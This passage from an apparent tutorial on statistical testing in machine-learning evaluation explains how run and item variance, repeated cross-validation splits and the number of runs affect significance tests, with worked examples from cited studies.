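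For R runs and M items, the previous section's formula divides the variance between runs by R, the variance between items by M, and the run-by-item variance by R × M. A test that pools all run-item pairs as if they were independent divides all three by R × M, so it omits most of the uncertainty about both new runs and new items. This makes pooling worse than McNemar's test on a single pair of models, which at least accounts correctly for the uncertainty about new items for those two models.

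A more careful researcher might average each item's score over the runs and then bootstrap the items. This accounts for the overlap between runs but treats the particular runs as fixed. To test the consequences, Knopov and Shvai simulated two methods of identical average quality, drew between 2 and 12 runs of each, and scored all of them on a shared test set of 4,000 items. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and the average model scored 0.6. They then computed a nominal 95 per cent interval for the difference by resampling only the items, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times in each setting.

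When true quality varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the interval contained the true difference, zero, only about 53 per cent of the time, so nearly half of the experiments would have shown a difference between equally good methods. This rate was the same with 2 runs as with 12. Averaging over more runs narrows the interval by reducing the effect of each run's luck with particular items, but the real error of the average shrinks at the same rate. The interval therefore remains too narrow by the same factor, about 2.7 judging from the coverage.

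### This test set, or new items like these

A t-test on run scores avoids this problem, but when every run meets the same items it concerns only the difference between the methods on this test set. Knopov and Shvai relate that quantity to the difference over the whole population of items as follows:

Δ(T) = Δ + d_A(T) − d_B(T).

Here T is the test set, Δ is the population difference (A minus B), and d_A(T) is how much better A does on T than in general. If T suits both methods equally, the last two terms cancel. Otherwise, their difference remains no matter how many runs there are.

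For a claim about the test set itself, a researcher needs only the spread between run scores. Adding the binomial variance p(1 − p)/M would be a mistake, because it measures how much scores would vary if the test items were redrawn, and the items in a fixed benchmark stay the same. On SST-2 the binomial variance is 3.6 times the observed variance between runs, so including it would more than double the standard error.

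A researcher making a claim about new items must allow for d_A(T) − d_B(T), either by resampling items or by drawing a fresh test set for every run. This can require many more runs. *Memory or a Clock?*, which compared an agent that has memory with one that has none, estimates that 21 pairs of runs would measure the difference in success rate to within 5 points on its fixed set of 64 maps, but that a claim about new maps would need 178 pairs. No number of runs would be enough to measure the memoryless agent's own success rate on new maps that precisely, because the draw of 64 maps alone contributes more than 5 points of uncertainty. Adding maps would therefore help far more than adding runs.

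| Procedure | What varies | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test or item bootstrap, one model per method | Items | This model beats that one on new items |
| t-test on run scores | Runs | This method beats that one on this test set |
| Two-level bootstrap | Runs and items | This method beats that one on new items |

"New items" here means items from the same source, not from other benchmarks.

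### Resampling runs and items together

The two-level bootstrap extends the item bootstrap to runs. Sellam and colleagues proposed a version that they call the Multi-Bootstrap, to accompany their release of the 25 MultiBERTs models. It works like this:

1. For each method, arrange the results in a table with one row per test item and one column per run.
2. Draw columns with replacement, as many as there are runs.
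3. Draw rows with replacement, as many as there are items, and use the same rows for every selected run of both methods.
4. Compute each selected run's score on the selected rows, average over the runs, and subtract one method's average from the other's.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form a confidence interval, and the share on the wrong side of zero is a one-sided p-value.

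In step 2, the researcher decides whether the runs are paired. If both methods start from the same pretrained models, the researcher should use the same columns for both, to take advantage of what the paired runs have in common. If the runs are unrelated, the researcher draws columns separately for each method. This assumes that the two methods' errors are uncorrelated, which is conservative unless the correlation is negative.

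Sellam and colleagues applied the procedure to gender bias in systems that decide which person a pronoun refers to. Their bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a system's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the occupation's real gender balance. To try to reduce the score, they gave each of the 25 original models further training on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.26, with p = 0.001 in a paired analysis.

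They then pretrained another 25 models from scratch on the altered text to see whether that worked better. The average score was lower again, at 0.19. Resampling only the runs gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. A researcher who had compared the 25 run scores on each side with an ordinary t-test would probably have reported a clear improvement. That claim would have been defensible for these 60 occupations, but the data do not establish it for occupations in general.

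Another of their results shows that a run has to include every stage of training that the claim is about. They chose two of the original pretrained models, one of which had looked unusual, and trained 25 pronoun systems on top of each. The bias scores differed by 0.20 (p = 0.009), although the two pretrained models differed only in seed. The finding is presumably right about those two models. But if someone had pretrained them by different methods to compare those methods, the 25 systems built on each model would have counted as one run. When each pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions, Sellam and colleagues resample the pretrained models and average over the versions.

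The procedure has a mathematical guarantee only for large samples. Sellam and colleagues prove that the resampled differences approach the right distribution as the numbers of runs and items both grow, provided that runs and items are drawn independently and scores have finite variance. The proof covers scores that are averages over items, such as accuracy. They conjecture that the result extends to other scores that behave similarly in large samples, and their own bias correlation depends on that conjecture.

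With two or three runs, the guarantee is of little use. Resampling n values and averaging them gives a variance that is only (n − 1)/n of the correct value, or half for two runs and two thirds for three. Knopov and Shvai work out the extreme case of two runs per method and negligible item noise. The 95 per cent interval stretches from the smallest to the largest difference between an A run and a B run, so it contains zero exactly when the two methods' ranges overlap. If the methods are equally good, the four scores are equally likely to fall in any order. In two of the six arrangements of A's and B's, both runs of one method beat both runs of the other. The interval therefore misses the true difference one time in three instead of one time in twenty.

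In their simulation, item noise reduced this effect somewhat. With a standard deviation between runs of 0.01, the two-level interval covered the true difference 84 per cent of the time with two runs per method, and 94 to 95 per cent with five to eight. When the runs agreed more closely on individual items, coverage fell to 73 per cent with two runs and was only 90 per cent with five. The interval can also be too wide. If most of the variation comes from each run's luck with particular items, resampling runs and items separately counts that variation about three times. Coverage was then 98 to 100 per cent, so the procedure would miss real differences.

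Knopov and Shvai ran into the small-sample problem in their own experiment, which compared two ways of training an image model using two runs of each. The two-level bootstrap gave a 95 per cent interval for the difference in AUROC of −0.005 to +0.016. Welch's method gave a 90 per cent interval of −0.032 to +0.043, more than three times as wide despite the lower confidence level. They recommend Welch's interval for three runs or fewer, and accept that it covers only the difference on the test set used. That seems right, though an interval this wide mostly shows that the experiment needs more runs.

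### Mixed-effects models

The other remedy is to write down a model of where the variation comes from and estimate its parts. A linear mixed-effects model combines fixed effects, such as the difference between two methods, with random effects, such as the difficulty of an item. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, propose fitting two such models to the item scores of every trained model that an experiment has produced:

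Y = β + b_s + ε (null model)

Y = β + β_c × I_c + b_s + ε (alternative model)

Y is the score of one trained model on one item, β is the baseline's average score, and b_s is how much easier or harder item s is than average. I_c is 1 for the new method and 0 for the baseline, so β_c is the difference between the methods. The random terms b_s and ε are normally distributed with variances σ²_s and σ²_res.

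The likelihood of a model, written ℓ₀ for the null model and ℓ₁ for the alternative, is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed scores when its parameters have their best-fitting values. The alternative model always fits at least as well as the null model, because the two are identical when β_c = 0. The likelihood-ratio test therefore measures how much better the alternative fits, using the statistic −2 ln(ℓ₀/ℓ₁). If the null model is true, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p below 0.05.

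The same kind of model can show which choices make scores vary. Hagmann and colleagues give each training setting its own random effect, and so divide the total variance into components for items, settings and an unexplained residual. From these they compute a reliability coefficient,

φ = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_Δ),

where σ²_Δ is the sum of all the components other than items. A coefficient near 1 means that an item gets much the same score however the researcher trained the model. They follow a convention from medical research that calls values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent.

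#### A summarisation method re-examined

Their main example is R3F, a fine-tuning method that Aghajanyan and colleagues introduced in 2021. R3F adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the input and penalises changes in the output, with a weight set by the parameter λ. Aghajanyan and colleagues applied it to BART, a language model, and reported a record score for summarising news articles. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between a summary and a human reference, R3F scored 44.38 and ordinary fine-tuning 44.16. Both scores were the best from ten seeds.

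Hagmann and colleagues retrained the baseline with 18 seeds. For R3F they trained 30 models, one for each combination of three values of λ, two types of noise and five seeds. When they compared the best R3F model with the best baseline model, R3F scored 44.72 and the baseline 44.15, with p below 0.0001 but an effect of only a tenth of a standard deviation. When they included all the models, the baseline scored higher, averaging 44.15 to R3F's 41.06, again with p below 0.0001.

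To find the cause, they estimated the variance components of R3F's ROUGE-1 scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below shows each component as a standard deviation in ROUGE points.

| Source | Variance | Share (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.00923 | 55.8 | 9.6 |
| λ | 0.00254 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Seed | 0.00012 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Type of noise | 0.00005 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
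| Residual | 0.00464 | 27.1 | 6.8 |

The reliability coefficient is the articles' share of the variance, 0.56, which is considered moderate. λ reduces reliability the most, since models trained with its largest value, 0.1, did worse. Hagmann and colleagues conclude that a record score with R3F depends on finding the right λ, although Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to make fine-tuning less sensitive to such settings.

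That diagnosis is convincing, but the seed's share of the variance and the reliability coefficient are both easy to misread. Hagmann and colleagues call the seed's contribution negligible because it is less than 1 per cent of the variance. That is its share of the variance in scores on single articles, whereas methods are compared by their average scores over a whole test set. Averaging over the roughly 11,500 articles in the standard test set reduces the articles' standard deviation from 9.6 points to about 0.09. With only one run per method, it does not reduce the seed's standard deviation of 1.1 points. That figure, though estimated only roughly from five seeds, is about twice R3F's winning margin in the comparison of best models. A high reliability coefficient therefore does not guarantee that one run per method is enough.

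The p-values are also a problem, because the two statistical models compared in the likelihood-ratio test have a random effect for items but none for runs or for λ. After accounting for each article's difficulty, the test treats all remaining variation as independent, so 30 trained models count as some 345,000 observations. This is a milder form of the pooling described above. If the three values of λ were a random sample of those people might use, their contribution to the standard error of R3F's average would be 5.0/√3, or 2.9 points, barely less than the baseline's lead of 3.1 points. If λ is not treated as random, because researchers choose it deliberately and would tune it, then an average over good and bad values is a poor guide to how the method performs in practice.

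The framework itself can handle this, because a researcher may add as many random effects as the design requires. For a claim about methods on new items, the alternative model should look more like

Y = β + β_c × I_c + b_item + b_item×method + b_run + ε.

The run effect b_run accounts for differences in quality between trained models, and b_item×method accounts for items that suit one method more than another. *Memory or a Clock?* uses a statistical model of this type and bases its tests on one value per seed because "maps are not replicates".

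Mixed-effects models require more assumptions than the two-level bootstrap. The random effects must be roughly normal and additive, and the levels of each random factor must be a fair sample of some larger population. Each item must have its own score, which rules out F1 over a whole test set, and right-or-wrong answers require a logistic version of the model. Once the model includes a run effect, the chi-squared approximation also needs a reasonable number of runs, so having only two or three is still a problem.

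In return, the researcher can ask when one method beats another. Hagmann and colleagues added each article's readability to the model, along with its interaction with the method. They did the same for word rarity. On ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, the best R3F model gained mostly on articles that were easy to read and used common words. These articles made up less than a quarter of the data.

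Both remedies treat the training data as fixed. Aghajanyan and colleagues had reported a much larger gain in ROUGE-1, from 24.19 to 30.31, on a second dataset, of Reddit posts, but had not published how they split the data into training and test sets. Hagmann and colleagues had to use a different split, and with it the best R3F model was significantly better on only one of the three ROUGE measures, by a small margin.

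## Why repeated splits of one dataset break the t-test

To find out how a method performs on new training data, a researcher needs several training sets, ideally each a fresh sample. Most researchers have only one dataset, and it is often small. Among the most heavily used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026, *Crossing the Validation Crisis*). Researchers therefore usually split the same dataset into training and test parts many times.

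K-fold cross-validation divides the dataset into K equal parts, called folds. Each method trains on all but one fold and is tested on the fold left out. This happens K times, leaving out a different fold each time, so each example is used for testing exactly once. The researcher can then shuffle the data and repeat the procedure. Ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation are common and give 100 scores per method. Another scheme draws a new random division each time, for any number of repeats. In both schemes, the two methods use the same splits, so each split gives one paired difference in scores.

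A t-test on the score differences between two methods assumes that the differences are independent, but they aren't. In 10-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, and the test items in one round are training examples in the other nine rounds. With repeated cross-validation or random splits, the test sets overlap as well. If the dataset contains examples that favour one method, that method benefits in many of the splits.

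### How correlation distorts the t statistic

Let x₁ to xₙ be the differences between the two methods' scores on n splits. Suppose that each has mean μ and variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average x̄ is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

Var(x̄) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More splits shrink the second term in the brackets but not the first. The variance therefore never falls below ρσ², because every split comes from the same dataset.

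Correlation also affects the sample variance s², which measures how far the differences lie from their own average. Anything that all the splits have in common moves the differences and their average together, so it doesn't show up in s². On average,

E[s²] = σ² (1 − ρ).

The t-test therefore makes two mistakes in the same direction. It starts from a variance that is too small, and then divides it by n as if every split brought new information. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the factor by which the researcher should multiply s²:

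Var(x̄) / E[s²] = 1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)

The ordinary t-test uses 1/n alone.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived this result and proposed a test that uses the whole factor. Since ρ is unknown, they replaced it with the share of the dataset that goes into each test set, n_te/(n_te + n_tr), where n_te and n_tr are the numbers of test and training examples. With this choice ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n_te/n_tr, and the test statistic is

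t = x̄ / ( s √(1/n + n_te/n_tr) ),

which the researcher compares with Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the corrected resampled t-test. It needs no more computation than the ordinary one.

### A worked example

Suppose that B beats A by an average of 0.5 points over ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation, and that the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The ordinary t-test gives

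t = 0.5 / (1.5 × √(1/100)) = 0.5 / 0.15 = 3.3,

with a p-value of about 0.001. In 10-fold cross-validation the test set is one ninth the size of the training set, so the corrected test gives

t = 0.5 / (1.5 × √(1/100 + 1/9)) = 0.5 / 0.52 = 0.96,

with a p-value of about 0.34. The strong result has disappeared.

The next table shows the effect of repeating the cross-validation more times while the mean and standard deviation stay the same. The last column gives the ordinary test's Type I error rate at the 5 per cent level, assuming that the methods are equally good and the differences are normally distributed with a true correlation of 0.1.

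| Repeats of 10-fold | Differences | Ordinary t | Corrected t | Type I error of ordinary test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 57 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 1.00 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 33.3 | 1.00 | 95 |
| No limit | No limit | Infinite | 1.00 | 100 |

With the ordinary t-test, a researcher can make almost any difference significant by running more repetitions, without collecting new data. The corrected t levels off at x̄/(s√(n_te/n_tr)) as repetitions increase, which is exactly 1 in this example. For 10-fold cross-validation, the average lead must be at least about 0.65 times the standard deviation of the differences to reach significance, however many repetitions are run. That is about one point in the example.

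The corrected test still detects differences that are large and consistent enough. Benavoli and colleagues compared two related classifiers, naive Bayes and averaged one-dependence estimators, using ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation on each of 54 datasets. The corrected test found a significant difference on 19 of them. On the first dataset, the mean difference was 1.94 points with a standard deviation of 1.58. The corrected test gave an absolute t of 3.5, whereas the ordinary test would have given 12.3.

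The ordinary test is still the usual choice in some fields. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues reviewed five years of articles in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of the 210 studies that clearly described a test on the scores from separate folds, 204 (97 per cent) used one that assumes independence, and the proportion did not fall over the period. Several members of the team had made the same mistake in earlier papers, which they cite. In their simulations of 420 scenarios, such tests had an average Type I error rate of 19 per cent after one round of 10-fold cross-validation, not far from the 15 per cent in the table, and the rate rose towards 100 per cent as they added repeats.

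### The correlation is a guess

The corrected test is a heuristic. Its algebra is exact when all pairs of splits have the same correlation, ρ, but the test uses an assumed value for ρ that the researcher cannot check from the scores.

To obtain that value, Nadeau and Bengio pretended that a model's error on a test item depends on the item and the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. The scores from two splits would then be correlated only because their test sets share items. If each test set is a random tenth of the data, two test sets share a tenth of their items on average, and the correlation is 0.1. Nadeau and Bengio call this a "naive surrogate" and say that it may make the variance estimate too large or too small.

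With real training methods, the correlation between splits can be higher or lower than the formula assumes. Overlapping training sets produce similar models, which raises the correlation. But if a method is sensitive to its training data, two of its models may make different errors on the same item, so the shared items contribute less correlation than assumed.

The reasoning also fits random splits better than K-fold cross-validation, where researchers mostly use it, a mismatch that Benavoli and colleagues mention in a footnote. The test sets in a single round of K-fold cross-validation don't overlap, so the same argument would make ρ zero, and the ordinary t-test would need no correction. The error rates that Zeng and colleagues found show that the correlation is not zero, presumably because of the shared training data. For a single round, then, the formula seems to give a correction of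 about the right size for reasons that have little to do with its derivation.

In the worked example, the guess for ρ hardly matters, because the difference would be significant only if ρ were below 0.02. The guess would matter more if the lead were 0.8 points. The corrected t would then be 1.5 if ρ were 0.1, which is not significant, and 2.1 if ρ were 0.05, which is significant.

Simulations provide the best support for the correction. Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 random samples of 300 examples each from a collection of 20,000 images of letters. On each sample they compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier deliberately weakened until it was no more accurate than the tree. At a 10 per cent significance level, the uncorrected test on repeated splits rejected the null hypothesis so often that they called its error rate "ridiculously high". With the usual nine tenths of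 the data used for training, the corrected test's error rate was close to 10 per cent or slightly lower. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

### Dietterich's five tests

Dietterich had already shown that the t-test on random splits was unreliable. He asked which of two methods would produce more accurate classifiers when trained on new datasets the same size as a small one the researcher already has. He compared five tests in an idealised simulation, then dropped the worst and tried the other four with real training methods on realistic data.

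| Test | Data used | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of two proportions | One split | Too high in some simulated cases | Low |
| McNemar's test | One split | Low | Slightly below 5×2 |
| t-test on random splits | Several random splits | Very high | Dropped after the simulation |
| t-test on folds | One round of 10-fold cross-validation | Somewhat too high | Highest |
| 5×2 cross-validation test | Five rounds of 2-fold cross-validation | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar |

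Some of the power of the t-test on folds probably comes from its excess of Type I errors, because a test that rejects the null hypothesis too often also detects more real differences. Dietterich preferred the 5×2 test to McNemar's for methods that are practical to train ten times.

His conclusion about McNemar's test may not hold for every method. Nadeau and Bengio simulated a similar test, a t-test over the items of a single test set, and it rejected the null hypothesis too often. Their training sets were small, and they used a classification tree, which can change greatly when a few training examples change.

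The 5×2 test was Dietterich's own invention. The researcher divides the data into two random halves, trains both methods on the first half and tests them on the second, then swaps the halves. This gives two differences, and five random divisions give ten. If dᵢ₁ and dᵢ₂ are the differences from division i, and d̄ᵢ is their average, the variance within that division is

sᵢ² = (dᵢ₁ − d̄ᵢ)² + (dᵢ₂ − d̄ᵢ)²

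and the test statistic is

t = d₁₁ / √[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²) / 5],

with five degrees of freedom.

The 5×2 test halves the data in each division, so the two training sets share no examples. Its numerator uses only the first of the ten differences, because averaging all ten would bring back the problem of correlated splits. The drawback is that the other nine help only to estimate the variance. When Nadeau and Bengio compared the tests, the 5×2 test had noticeably less power than the corrected t-test, even though they handicapped the corrected test by discarding 40 per cent of its data. The 5×2 test's result also applies to methods trained on only half of the researcher's examples.

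A more awkward problem is that the result depends on which difference comes first. Suppose that the five divisions give these differences, in percentage points:

| Division | First half as test set | Second half as test set | sᵢ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

The average of the last column is 0.264, so t = 1.6/√0.264 = 3.1 and p is about 0.03. The result would not have been significant with any of the other nine differences in the numerator. If the researcher had happened to start with the 0.2 in the fifth division, t would have been 0.4.

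Ethem Alpaydın revised the test in 1999 to remove this dependence. His version squares all ten differences:

F = (sum of all ten dᵢⱼ²) / (2 × sum of the five sᵢ²)

This is the average of the ten squared t statistics that the researcher could have obtained from different starting points. Under the null hypothesis, it approximately follows an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In the example, F is 8.20/2.64 = 3.1, which is below the 5 per cent cut-off of 4.74, so the difference is not significant.

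### When a test contradicts itself

The outcome of Alpaydın's test still depends on how the researcher happened to divide the data, though no longer on the order of the differences. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, argued that this dependence deserves as much attention as Type I and Type II errors. In their terms, a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on the random partition of the data. Two researchers with the same dataset, methods and test may then reach opposite conclusions because their software shuffled the examples differently.

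If a test gives a significant result on a share q of all possible partitions of a dataset, two researchers who each choose a partition at random will agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

If a test has probability q of finding a significant difference on each run, two independent runs agree 82 per cent of the time when q is 0.9, and only half the time when q is 0.5. Bouckaert and Frank measured how often several popular tests gave the same result when repeated, using standard training methods and benchmark datasets. Demšar reports that they found the 5×2 test unsatisfactory and chose the corrected resampled t-test instead. Bouckaert separately advised against sign tests, which count only how often each method wins, because their replicability is low.

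Replicability is a good reason to repeat cross-validation. With many repeats, the average and standard deviation of the differences converge to values that depend only on the dataset, so everyone who runs the corrected test on that dataset gets nearly the same result. But replicability doesn't make a test valid. With enough repeats, the ordinary t-test also becomes perfectly replicable, because it finds a significant difference every time.

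### Why the variance has no unbiased estimate

A single cross-validation doesn't contain the information needed for a better estimate of ρ. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula applied to the errors from K-fold cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every training method and data source.

Their proof is short. Let N be the number of examples, m the number in each fold, and eᵢ the error on example i when it is a test item. (For a comparison, eᵢ is the difference between the two methods' errors.) Because the examples are random draws and their order makes no difference, only three quantities determine the variance of the average error:

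- v, the variance of a single error
- ω, the covariance of two errors in the same fold, which come from the same trained model
- γ, the covariance of two errors in different folds, whose models have most of their training data in common

The variance of the average is

[v + (m − 1)ω + (N − m)γ] / N.

Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimate would have to be a weighted sum of products eᵢeⱼ. The expected value of such a product is the relevant covariance plus μ², where μ is the true average error. If the weights on the three kinds of product add up to a, b and c, the estimate has the expected value

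a(v + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²).

To match the variance in every case, a must be 1/N, b must be (m − 1)/N and c must be (N − m)/N. The unknown μ² must also drop out, which requires a + b + c = 0. But those three values add to 1, so no weights satisfy both conditions.

If γ is large, the errors in a dataset tend to be too high or too low together, which can't be distinguished from a different value of μ using that dataset alone. A full round of cross-validation gives one observation of the average error, and one observation isn't enough to estimate a variance. Bengio and Grandvalet add that splitting the same data again doesn't help, because the new errors are not an independent sample. The theorem also covers 2-fold cross-validation, even though the training sets don't overlap, because each half is the test set for the other.

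Despite the theorem, the bias in an estimate can be small. Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three contributions to the variance in simulated 10-fold cross-validation of linear regression with 30 input variables. With well-behaved data and a large sample, nearly all the variance came from v, so ignoring the correlations would have done little harm. With small samples, γ mattered a great deal. When they added outliers, γ contributed about as much as v even with 20 examples per model parameter.

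Nadeau and Bengio proposed a second test that gets around the theorem by changing the experiment. It splits the dataset into two random halves and runs the whole comparison separately in each. The two averages, μ̂₁ and μ̂₂, are independent and have the same expected value, μ, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so (μ̂₁ − μ̂₂)²/2 is an unbiased estimate of the variance of each. Repeating this with five to ten different pairs of halves makes the estimate more stable.

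This estimates the variance for a dataset half the size. Nadeau and Bengio expect that variance to be larger than the variance for the full dataset, so their test, the conservative Z, should err on the side of missing real differences. In their simulations, its power was similar to that of the corrected t-test, which takes much less computation.

Zeng and colleagues recently returned to this idea with a test called SHARP, for "split-half repeated". It also produces pairs of independent results and uses them to estimate the variance and the correlation separately. They compared it with 12 existing tests and found that it controlled false positives and had at least as much power as the other valid tests. Researchers who can change their cross-validation design therefore no longer have to guess ρ.

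### What repeated splits are still good for

None of this makes repeated splitting a waste of effort. Eve and colleagues asked how much it improves the estimate of a single method's score. They express the benefit as a sample gain, which is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to measure performance equally precisely. If the correlation between splits equals the test fraction, as in Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, then K splits with 20 per cent of the data for testing should give a gain of about

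K / (1 + 0.2 × (K − 1)),

or 4.2 for 20 splits and 4.9 for 200. The gain can never exceed 5.

On simulated regression data, two stable methods behaved almost exactly like this. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression, had a gain of 4.1 after 20 splits and 4.8 after 200, and an ensemble of decision trees had gains of 4.3 and 4.9. Two less stable methods had much larger gains after 200 splits, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on randomly generated features. In experiments with medical images and restaurant and shop reviews, 20 splits gave gains of up to about 11.

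The results for stable methods are good evidence for the approximation, and those for unstable methods suggest that it overstates the correlation. But these results don't directly give a better value of ρ for the t-test. Eve and colleagues subtracted each trained model's true performance before measuring the noise, so the gain leaves out differences in quality between the models. They also studied individual methods, whereas the t-test uses differences between methods.

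Researchers can predict the gain from more splits after running about three. For each pair of splits, they measure the correlation between the two models' errors on the test items the splits share. They then average these correlations over the pairs and multiply by the test fraction. Eve and colleagues call the result redundancy. Twenty splits should give a gain of about 4 if the redundancy is 0.2, and about 10 if it is 0.05. Retraining on one fixed split does not reduce item-level variance, so it cannot replace new splits.

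More splits also help to rank methods correctly, although a significance test may not confirm the ranking. Eve and colleagues trained three image classifiers to recognise cancer in tissue samples, using small sets of 30 to 800 images, and determined the true ranking from almost 245,000 other images. With 640 training images, one network was about 4 points worse than each of the others. It ranked last about three quarters of the time with a single split, and in all 50 repetitions of the experiment with 20 splits. The corrected t-test on the same 20 splits was significant in only about 30 per cent of the repetitions. In nine of the 14 comparisons with a real difference, the test was never significant with 20 splits.

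When a network was compared with itself, the corrected test rejected in fewer than 3 per cent of cases on average, below the nominal 5 per cent. The correction may therefore be somewhat too severe here, but the main limit is the amount of data. With a fifth of the data used for testing, the average difference must be roughly as large as the standard deviation between splits for significance, and adding splits does not reduce this requirement.

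Repeated splits can also change which method appears better. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews at a time. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on most individual splits, but its training occasionally failed badly, and BERT's average was about half a point higher. BERT came out ahead in 24 per cent of repetitions when they used a single split, and in 56 per cent when they averaged 20 splits. Someone who can detect a failed run and restart it might still prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

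## How the number of runs decides what is significant

Further splits of one dataset eventually stop adding information, but retraining with new seeds does not. When the training data and test set are fixed, each new seed gives an independent observation of how well a method does on them. The standard error of the average difference between two methods then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. The same true difference can therefore be significant or not, depending on how many runs the researcher does.

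### Enough runs make any difference significant

Two different training methods almost never have exactly the same expected score. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual null hypothesis of no difference is false before the experiment begins, so rejecting it shows little more than that the researcher collected enough data. In Jordan's experiments, which had 60,000 runs per setting, the CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. With that many runs of each of two methods, a difference of 0.0017 points, or about a sixth of one image on a test set of 10,000, would be significant.

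Benavoli and colleagues give an example from their comparison of naive Bayes with averaged one-dependence estimators. On a medical dataset called hepatitis, the corrected t-test gave p = 0.077 with 15 of their 100 cross-validation results and p = 0.048 with all 100, so the difference became significant at the 0.05 level when they used more results. Yet they report that the plausible differences all lay within one percentage point, which they consider too small to matter.

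This example understates the problem, because the corrected test limits how far extra splits can lower p. The two p-values correspond to t statistics of about 1.9 and 2.0. More than half of the fall in p comes from the extra degrees of freedom, which lower the cut-off from 2.14 to 1.98. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, t would level off, and further repeats could not push p much below 0.04. There is no such ceiling on t when the repeats are new seeds on fixed data.

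A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data, so it is a poor guide to either. Benavoli and colleagues got p-values of 0.62 and 0.60 on two other datasets. On the first, nearly all the differences between the two classifiers were below one point, which suggests they are equivalent there. On the second, the differences were much more spread out, so it would be unsafe to conclude that the classifiers are equivalent.

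### Why p is not the probability that the methods are equal

Researchers calculate p by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so p cannot measure how likely that assumption is. The likelihood that the null hypothesis is true also depends on how often new ideas work and how often the test detects the ones that do.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which 10 help and 90 make no difference. At the 5 per cent level, the 90 useless ideas produce 4.5 significant results on average. If the tests have 80 per cent power, the 10 good ideas produce 8 on average, so 36 per cent of the significant results are false. If the tests have only 30 per cent power, the good ideas produce 3 and the false share rises to 60 per cent, even though the significance level is the same.

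Benavoli and colleagues complain both that the null hypothesis is always false and that significance tests do not give its probability. But if two methods can never perform exactly equally, the null hypothesis has probability zero, and nobody needs an experiment to find that out. Researchers want to know which method is better and by how much.

Defenders of significance testing can answer much of this criticism. A confidence interval for hepatitis would run from just above zero to about twice the observed difference, so readers would see how small the difference was. A significant result also supports a claim about which method is better, which is informative even when exact equality was never plausible. Researchers can also choose the number of runs in advance so that the test is likely to detect differences that matter and unlikely to detect trivial ones. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the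 Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, cites several authors who consider p-values meaningful when used sensibly, and thinks it unrealistic to abandon the tests altogether.

These remedies still don't give the probability that B is better than A, which requires a prior. They do keep trivial differences from being treated as important, but that problem is rare when training takes a lot of compute, and most experiments have too few runs for trivial differences to reach significance.

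### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that each method's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and that the true difference between the methods is Δ. The number of runs per method that a two-sided test needs is approximately

n = 2σ² (z_α + z_power)² / Δ².

For a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, z_α is 1.96 and z_power is 0.84, so n is about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². The factor of 2 is there because both methods vary. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the formula gives these numbers:

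| True difference (points) | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 392 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. For small samples, the formula gives slightly too few runs because it treats σ as known, when σ has to be estimated. An exact calculation for the t-test gives 6 runs instead of 4 in the first row and 17 instead of 16 in the second.

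When training is unstable, detecting a difference between methods can take an impractical number of runs. If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 points, for example, detecting a difference of 2 points would take 98 runs per method. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes reinforcement-learning experiments on language models, all run on one or a few graphics processors. Few researchers with that equipment could train each method 98 times.

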